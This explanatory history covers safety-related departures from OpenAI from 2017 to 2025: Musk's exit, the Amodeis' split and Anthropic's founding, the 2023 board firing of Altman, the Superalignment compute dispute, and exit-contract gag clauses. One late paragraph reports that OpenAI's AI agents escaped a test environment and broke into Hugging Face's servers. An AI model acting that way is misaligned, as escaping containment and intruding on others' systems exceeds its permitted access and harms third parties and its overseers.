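# Safety disagreements and the departures from OpenAI, 2017–2025

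## How a dispute over OpenAI's commitments led to Anthropic, 2017–2021

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Its stated mission is to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Between 2017 and 2025, several groups of its leaders and staff left. Some said that OpenAI was neglecting the dangers of the technology, and some founded rivals, the best known being Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The people involved still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to the departures.

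People leave a company like OpenAI for roughly four kinds of reason. Those who leave for safety reasons think the company's work or releases are too dangerous, or its precautions too weak. Those who leave over trust think its leaders are dishonest or unwilling to keep commitments. Control reasons concern who holds authority, sets the direction or gets the credit. People who leave for commercial reasons want to pursue a product, a market or a bigger financial reward.

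A person can resign for several of these reasons at once, because a single event can give rise to them all. Suppose a chief executive promises a safety review and then skips it. A researcher who quits over that may fear the unreviewed model, no longer trust the chief executive, and have decided that reviews will only happen in a laboratory she runs herself. It is often hard to tell which reason was the real one, but it can be easier to find out what the person would have accepted in order to stay.

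### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it did not need to make money and could therefore put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Its backers had committed $1 billion. The founders originally wrote of spreading AI as widely "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted that wording in full, but the copy now on OpenAI's site omits "safely". OpenAI wrote on an early web page that its staff, then sixty people, worked "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain".

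OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI but thought it dangerous, mostly because a system far more capable than its makers could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that was only slightly wrong. Research on making AI systems pursue what people intend is called alignment. Altman wrote on his blog in 2015 that such a machine might wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal. OpenAI (2019) later added two other dangers: malicious people subverting working systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving anyone's life. The founders also feared an "AGI dictatorship", in which whoever held the technology would hold power over everyone else.

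In 2018 OpenAI turned these worries into a charter, which declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it must put humanity's interests before its own. The most unusual commitment was the merge-and-assist clause, which said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The reasoning is that two laboratories in a close race each have a reason to skimp on precautions, which disappears if one of them drops out. Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who led OpenAI's safety team, has said that he began drafting the charter and pressed for this clause in weeks of talks with Altman and Brockman. OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it issued in April 2026, as Euronews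 (2026) reported.

A nonprofit can easily make such a promise because it has no shareholders. But by 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. In March 2019 they created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. When it announced the company, OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. The cap no longer exists. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a company that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as a public benefit corporation,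 which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

### Musk's exit

The search for money had already led to the departure of Musk, an OpenAI founder who runs Tesla and SpaceX. He gave the laboratory $38 million in its first years. He had publicly warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he worried in particular that Google's laboratory DeepMind would reach AGI first.

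In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that it needed a for-profit arm and began to negotiate who would own it. According to the emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50 and 60 per cent of the equity. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and his influence would fall to a quarter once the board had sixteen members. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, which OpenAI existed to prevent. They also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him, saying that his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.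 He then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. In January 2018 he said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he resigned.

Musk's fear about safety was a fear of Google, and he took it as an argument for more money and speed at OpenAI. He does not ask for more caution in any of these emails. He asked for control and did not get it. Brockman testified in court in 2026 that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", as reported in TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* (2026).

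OpenAI selected most of this evidence while Musk was suing it, and some of the rest is awkward for the company. Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that Musk could correctly complain that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman and Sutskever were then weighing Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit, and they never agreed because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and convert later. Musk argued in his lawsuit, filed in 2024, that Altman had used his fears about AI to get money from him. In May 2026 the jury rejected the claims after two hours, and the judge dismissed them (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in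 $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the question of who was honest in 2017 is still open.

### The quarrel with the Amodeis

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. His sister Daniela followed from the payments company Stripe. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, led a philanthropic funder of OpenAI and sat on OpenAI's board. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin (2026) reconstructed the falling-out in *The Wall Street Journal* from interviews with people at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei's own side is in private notes he kept for years, some of which became public in 2026. The notes are partisan, but he had the advantage of writing much of them while he was still at OpenAI.

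The dispute began in the autumn of 2017, when an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could act as a coordinator among AI companies, and eventually between them and the US government. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. OpenAI has denied that the idea was serious, and Hagey and Jin themselves write that people discussed it only briefly. The episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done, but it suggests that Amodei lost confidence in Brockman early.

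The next dispute was over who was in charge. When Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever, who had helped Musk draw up a list of employees' contributions before a round of firings. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not run the company, and Altman promised. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could remove him as chief executive if he did badly. All three men have confirmed that some such understanding existed. Brockman calls it informal and says Altman offered it unasked and over their objections; Altman disputes that he offered it in exchange for the job. Amodei understandably felt misled, although Altman could have kept both promises, since the power to dismiss a chief executive is not the same as running the company.

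In the spring of 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and Amodei's team feared that the terms would override the charter. Amodei had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates and did not oppose it in itself. By his account, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman accepted the top one, which was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He says that when Altman denied the provision was there, he read it aloud to him and finally had to get another colleague to confirm it. Altman does not remember this.

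Even with the provision, OpenAI could have kept its charter promise to stop competing and to assist without a merger, by halting its own work and lending its staff. On that reading, eighty per cent looks high. But only three months earlier, OpenAI had itself described the commitment as a willingness to merge even at the expense of its investors, and it had now given an investor, Microsoft, a veto over a merger. The commitment was meant for the moment when walking away would cost the most money, and Microsoft would then have the most to lose.

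This is the best-documented point at which a safety commitment gave way, but Amodei stayed for another eighteen months. According to Hagey and Jin, much of the fighting before and after the Microsoft deal was about rank, credit and Brockman. One quarrel concerned the GPT project, the line of language models that later produced ChatGPT. Brockman wanted to work on it. Amodei, then research director, firmly opposed his involvement, and Daniela, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than take him on. Amodei told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Brockman stayed off the project.

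Amodei also felt that others took credit for his work. He was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to the charter than he had, discussed it on a podcast. In 2018 he was angry to find out by accident that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Amodei, now vice president of research, would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

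The truce lasted a few months. According to the Amodeis, Altman called them into a room and accused them of plotting against him, citing another executive as his source. They say Daniela fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". In March 2020 he asked the leadership to write reviews of one another, and Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had seen the review beforehand and judged it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point. The published accounts do not make clear whether those processes were safety precautions or office politics.

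Toward the end of 2020, a group formed around Amodei to start its own company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei set two conditions: he would report directly to the board, and he would not work with Brockman. These conditions are probably the best single clue to his motives. His 2019 list had been about safety, with the charter at the top, but now he was asking for authority and for distance from two men he did not trust. He may still have cared about the safety demands, since a research chief who answered to the board could have enforced them. But the conditions suggest that he no longer saw any value in Altman's promises.

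In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that put the disagreement in more general terms. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public good" company would do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. Amodei's ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Later accounts can easily overlook that he still wanted a commercial side.

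### The reasons the founders gave, then and later

Neither side mentioned the dispute in public. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well, and Amodei had told the staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, at least nine other employees joined the two Amodeis. When Anthropic (2021) introduced itself in May 2021, it wrote of making AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust.

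Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment, citing two people familiar with it. Daniela Amodei instead said in March 2022 that the founders had wanted to make "this focused kind of research bet" together, a remark Matuschak quotes in his notes on the company, *Anthropic AI*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (2024), Dario Amodei denied that they had left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He said that what mattered was how a company went about these things, and that arguing with someone else's vision was a waste of effort.

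Amodei's later accounts of why he left put even more weight on trust. In 2025 he said that safety work fails under leaders whose motives are not sincere, since "you're just contributing to something bad" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He was plainest in a June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He told her that there had been valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him about safety too. He said he could not continue because he felt that OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed.

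There is reason to discount all of these statements. The polite ones from 2020 came while lawyers were negotiating the exit. By 2026 the two companies were competing for customers and preparing to go public, and Anthropic had an interest in looking like the trustworthy one. Hagey and Jin report that its staff speak of a strategy to cast it as the "healthy alternative". But Amodei did not invent the complaint about honesty for the competition, since he had already written in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Altman attributes the criticism of his honesty to a tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. Bloomberg's broadcast version, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), includes his remark that he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company.

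### The founders' own part in the race

Some critics who share the founders' fears about AI think this argument excuses them too easily. Amodei and several of the colleagues who left with him had built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that showed how much language systems improve with more data and computing power. The journalist Karen Hao, in her book on OpenAI, describes Amodei arguing that the company should scale up as fast as possible and hold back the release. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as a large experiment, and he prevailed over colleagues who preferred to go step by step. His team then published the "scaling laws" that describe the improvement and the paper on GPT-3, and the critics think these publications showed every competitor what to do next.

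The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports Amodei's explanation that the larger models began as a by-product of safety research. He and his future co-founders had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, but it did not work on a model as small as GPT-1. Amodei had already told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so his explanation is not just hindsight.

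This defence works better for GPT-2 than for GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also does not explain why the team published its methods. Amodei's circle also argued that someone else would soon have done the same. That may be true, but Google had invented the underlying technique, and its head of AI research could not persuade executives there to invest heavily in it until ChatGPT appeared.

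The criticism also narrows the safety reasons that could explain the departures. The people who founded Anthropic were concerned about who would decide what to do with OpenAI's powerful models, and whether those people would keep their word. They did not leave because OpenAI was building the models too quickly. They had pushed for that speed themselves, and in 2026 Amodei still presented the early belief in scaling as something that set his founding team apart.

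## Why the board removed Altman in 2023 and safety staff resigned in 2024

After Amodei's group left, people inside OpenAI who distrusted its leaders had one strong remedy left, the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Many of the remaining safety researchers resigned over the next year.

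The board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

### What the directors had heard

In December 2022, while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several of the model's features. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let users adapt the model to their own tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released a version of the model there through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Altman had not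 mentioned this release while briefing the directors for hours.

Neither lapse caused a security crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's policy research, testified in 2026 that the model released in India was not a huge risk in itself, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She was concerned because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". People who skip a review when the stakes are low are likely to skip it when a launch worth billions depends on it.

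Altman had also not told the board that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). After GPT-4 came out, the alignment researcher Jan Leike emailed board members that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that the company put product and revenue first, more capable AI second, and alignment and safety third.

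The last incident, in 2023, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that it did not need safety approval, and cited the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon. When she checked with Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI has since called the matter "not a big deal".

### The memos, the firing and the return

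Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a run of departures by other directors. An independent director, probably D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Journalists who later reviewed his material described about seventy pages, which may have included a second memo he wrote, about Brockman. He sent the memos as disappearing messages because he feared leaks, and he kept them from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

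The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever believed what she told him without checking it. He never spoke to Kwon. He admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had opposed one. The memo named people the directors might want to question, but as far as he knew, no director did. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. But the directors also had other evidence, since Toner had discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals herself.

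On 17 November the board fired Altman, removed Brockman as a director, and said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It made Murati interim chief executive. She thought Altman had been deceptive and was "creating chaos", but she testified that she wanted him to stay in the job. She feared that the company would collapse, and she pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully.

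Within days, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories had reasons besides confidence in Altman. The investment firm Thrive was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell shares worth millions. Thrive suspended the deal and indicated that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. The board had given the staff almost no explanation, and colleagues called people who hesitated to sign. Quartz reported that Leike and two other members of his team, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, were among those who did not sign or were slow to do so.

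Sutskever signed as well. He testified that he was not worried about his own shares but thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. When executives told the board the same thing, he recalled, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her answer is defensible given the charter's duty to humanity, but Sutskever disagreed, and almost nobody on the staff seems to have agreed with her.

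That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it" and remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, joined a call and expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

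Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive but could not make the staff work for anyone but Altman.

### Whether safety was the cause

After the crisis, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. They attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever told the same court that the way Altman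 behaved was "not conducive to any grand goal", such as building AGI safely, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including some of what he said about safety reviews, not because they thought GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. A part-time board learns mostly from the chief executive whether a company has tested its models, so if the directors could not rely on Altman's word, they could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments. McCauley said that overseeing the company was the board's mandate and that its "primary way to do that was being called into question".

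The board dismissed Altman mainly because it did not trust him, and safety was a large part of why trust mattered so much. If Altman had told the directors about the India release himself, they would hardly have fired him over that low-risk mistake. Many of the other complaints had little to do with safety. According to the memos, he had offered the same job to two people and had told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

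Control of the company was also a factor. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, although Sutskever had already wanted him gone for a long time. Toner's board seat was in danger after she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner out. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing Toner.

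WilmerHale's conclusions are hard to check because the firm never wrote a report and instead briefed two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, orally. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, while some of the lawyers involved called it independent and careful. The published summary does not wholly favour Altman, since it accepts that the old board's statement about his candour accurately gave the board's reasons for removing him.

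Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The verdict in Musk's case decided only whether Musk had sued before the deadline, so it did not settle whether Altman's claim was true.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Altman had earlier talked of committing a billion dollars to the problem, perhaps as a prize for researchers worldwide, but came to favour an in-house team. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The promise was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike has called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

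Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. One of the team's researchers added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to 20 per cent. The team drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Five of the six said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and the other said it had been there from the start.

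The promise was vague, which gave OpenAI a partial defence. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not broken the promise by May 2024, when it dissolved the team after ten months. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of total compute would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips.

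This defence is not very convincing. Even 5 per cent a year is at least two and a half times what the four people reported. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the compute later, it could have said so when it turned down the team's requests. Instead, when Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, it hardly matters how the 20 per cent was to be spread over four years.

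### The people who resigned in 2024

Leike resigned in May 2024. His posts, collected in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, describe a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership about "the company's core priorities". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. His team had been "sailing against the wind", he wrote, and "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had told the board much the same a year earlier, so he did not invent the complaint when he resigned. He also had some reason to distrust Altman. When Altman told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan to raise trillions of dollars for chip production, Leike wrote to ask him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it. But Leike asked for chips and a change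 of priorities, and of all those who left, he perhaps had the clearest safety reason for leaving.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with the rising stakes of more powerful models. They favoured close testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. This is a serious position, since researchers can learn a great deal from existing systems, but it does not explain why OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to the other approach ten months earlier.

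Sutskever announced his departure in the same week and made no complaint about safety. Fortune (2024) quoted him calling the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and reported that he was leaving for a project of personal interest. Asked under oath why he left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He had reasons to be polite, since his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026 and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. A former colleague remembers him telling a staff meeting that nearly everyone there would have to switch to safety work within a few years, but he has never given safety as his reason for leaving. He had not returned to work since the attempt to remove Altman, and losing that fight may explain his exit as well as anything else.

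Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, left in April 2024. He wrote on his web page, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had thought about leaving before the board crisis, and that the removal of the safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's lobbyists had growing influence over what could be published. His concerns about safety and trust were closely linked, because he thought AGI was fairly near and did not trust the people who would be in charge of it.

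Saunders had worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and managed a team of four that studied the inner workings of language models. Posting online as William_S, he wrote that he had resigned on 15 February 2024. When a reader asked why, he answered "No comment". OpenAI's exit contracts then barred departing staff from criticising the company. By July he was speaking freely. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and resigned because he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI". He accepted that nobody can build AGI without any risk, but wanted the company to take every reasonable precaution.

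In September 2024, William Saunders told the US Senate that he had "lost faith that by themselves they [OpenAI] will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). As evidence, he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

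The two people who left the AGI readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, were milder in their criticism. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left in October 2024. He wrote that he could do more useful research outside OpenAI, wanted to be less biased, and had done what he came to do, according to Newsio's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns* (2024). He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, a statement that headlines emphasized. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that whether the laboratories were on course to be ready in time was a separate question. He was worried about safety but did not give this as his reason for leaving.

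OpenAI broke up his team and offered its members other jobs. Campbell could not find one that let her continue her work, and left at the end of the year. She would probably have stayed if OpenAI had kept the team. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without work like hers. She was also concerned that the directors appointed after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced. In her farewell message, she thanked OpenAI for supporting "neglected, slightly weird" policy research and said it broke her heart a little that she could not see a place to continue it there. Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's company xAI.

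### How many left, and what OpenAI replied

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that only about sixteen of the about thirty people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described people "individually giving up", without coordinating. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was among those who had left.

Neither of them gave a figure for the rest of OpenAI's staff, so there is no direct comparison with ordinary turnover. As a rough guide, a group of thirty with turnover of 20 per cent a year would lose about four people in eight months. This group lost about fourteen, which is high even if Kokotajlo's count was off by several people. The count is not evidence of why they left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for all of them, and some may have left simply because OpenAI had dissolved their team. OpenAI also fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024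 for allegedly leaking information.

Some reporting from 2024 supports the departing employees' complaint about priorities. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a major new model, before its launch.

Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches, announced his exit in January 2025. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", according to Fortune (2025), and wondered whether humanity would survive until he retired. His objection was to the race between laboratories, which OpenAI could not have ended alone, and he did not single the company out. He described "a really bad equilibrium" in which a laboratory that wants to be careful has to speed up because others can cut corners to catch up.

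OpenAI responded to the 2024 departures by saying it was "proud of our track record" on safety and that debate about the risks was crucial. It set up a safety and security committee after dissolving the Superalignment team, and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. In February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. In an interview published that spring, Altman insisted that safety remained a priority but also said that "my vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". Asked for specifics, he said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

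## What departing staff could say in public, and what they said

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, so the reasons they gave for leaving were even less complete than such reasons usually are. Saunders began to speak freely about his resignation only after the company released former staff from that promise.

### The exit contract

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested over time. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good. But the company that held OpenAI's staff equity had almost unlimited power under its incorporation papers to take equity back from people who had left, or to stop them selling it.

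Employees who resigned were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested equity, according to a separation letter obtained by Vox. A release of claims is a promise not to sue. The exit papers also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who saw the agreement, reported that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

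A court might not have enforced the agreement, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. But few people would risk most of their savings to test that in court.

Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. His refusal left him free to talk about the agreement, and he confirmed publicly that he had given up a large sum to avoid signing it. Piper published the terms on 17 May 2024.

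Altman apologised the next day and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, Gizmodo reported. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published the separation letter, signed by Kwon, and the incorporation papers, signed by Altman, which made both statements harder to believe. Chief executives often sign long legal documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence.

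Within a week of Piper's article, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Kokotajlo had therefore not lost his equity. OpenAI also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

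Anthropic also used such clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged this online in July 2024 and said the company had begun to remove them.

### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

Because of these contracts, a polite farewell or a silent exit before May 2024 is poor evidence that someone was content. Former employees who hold OpenAI equity still have a financial reason not to criticize the company, since criticism could lower the equity's value. Staff who stayed faced other limits. Brundage cited restrictions on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving.

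There are also reasons to discount some of the criticism. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within two weeks of publishing his complaints about OpenAI. Other critics were campaigning for legislation. In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) urged California to pass SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. They wrote that OpenAI had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses", and contrasted this with Anthropic's engagement with the bill, although they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

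Someone who leaves because they think a technology is dangerous will naturally campaign for rules on it, and that doesn't make them an unreliable witness. But campaigners choose the facts that help them, so their most useful statements are those that outsiders can check, or that they made before they had anything to promote, like Leike's 2023 email to the board.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, signed by name. The other six OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. OpenAI had dropped its exit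 terms less than two weeks before, but its staff were evidently still cautious.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much about their systems' abilities and dangers that outsiders do not, have only weak obligations to tell governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. OpenAI's board had failed to remove Altman only seven months earlier. The signatories concluded that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but their contracts stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

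In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the incident and warned the government. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

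The letter asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using contracts or vested equity to prevent criticism about risks;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

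The request about confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

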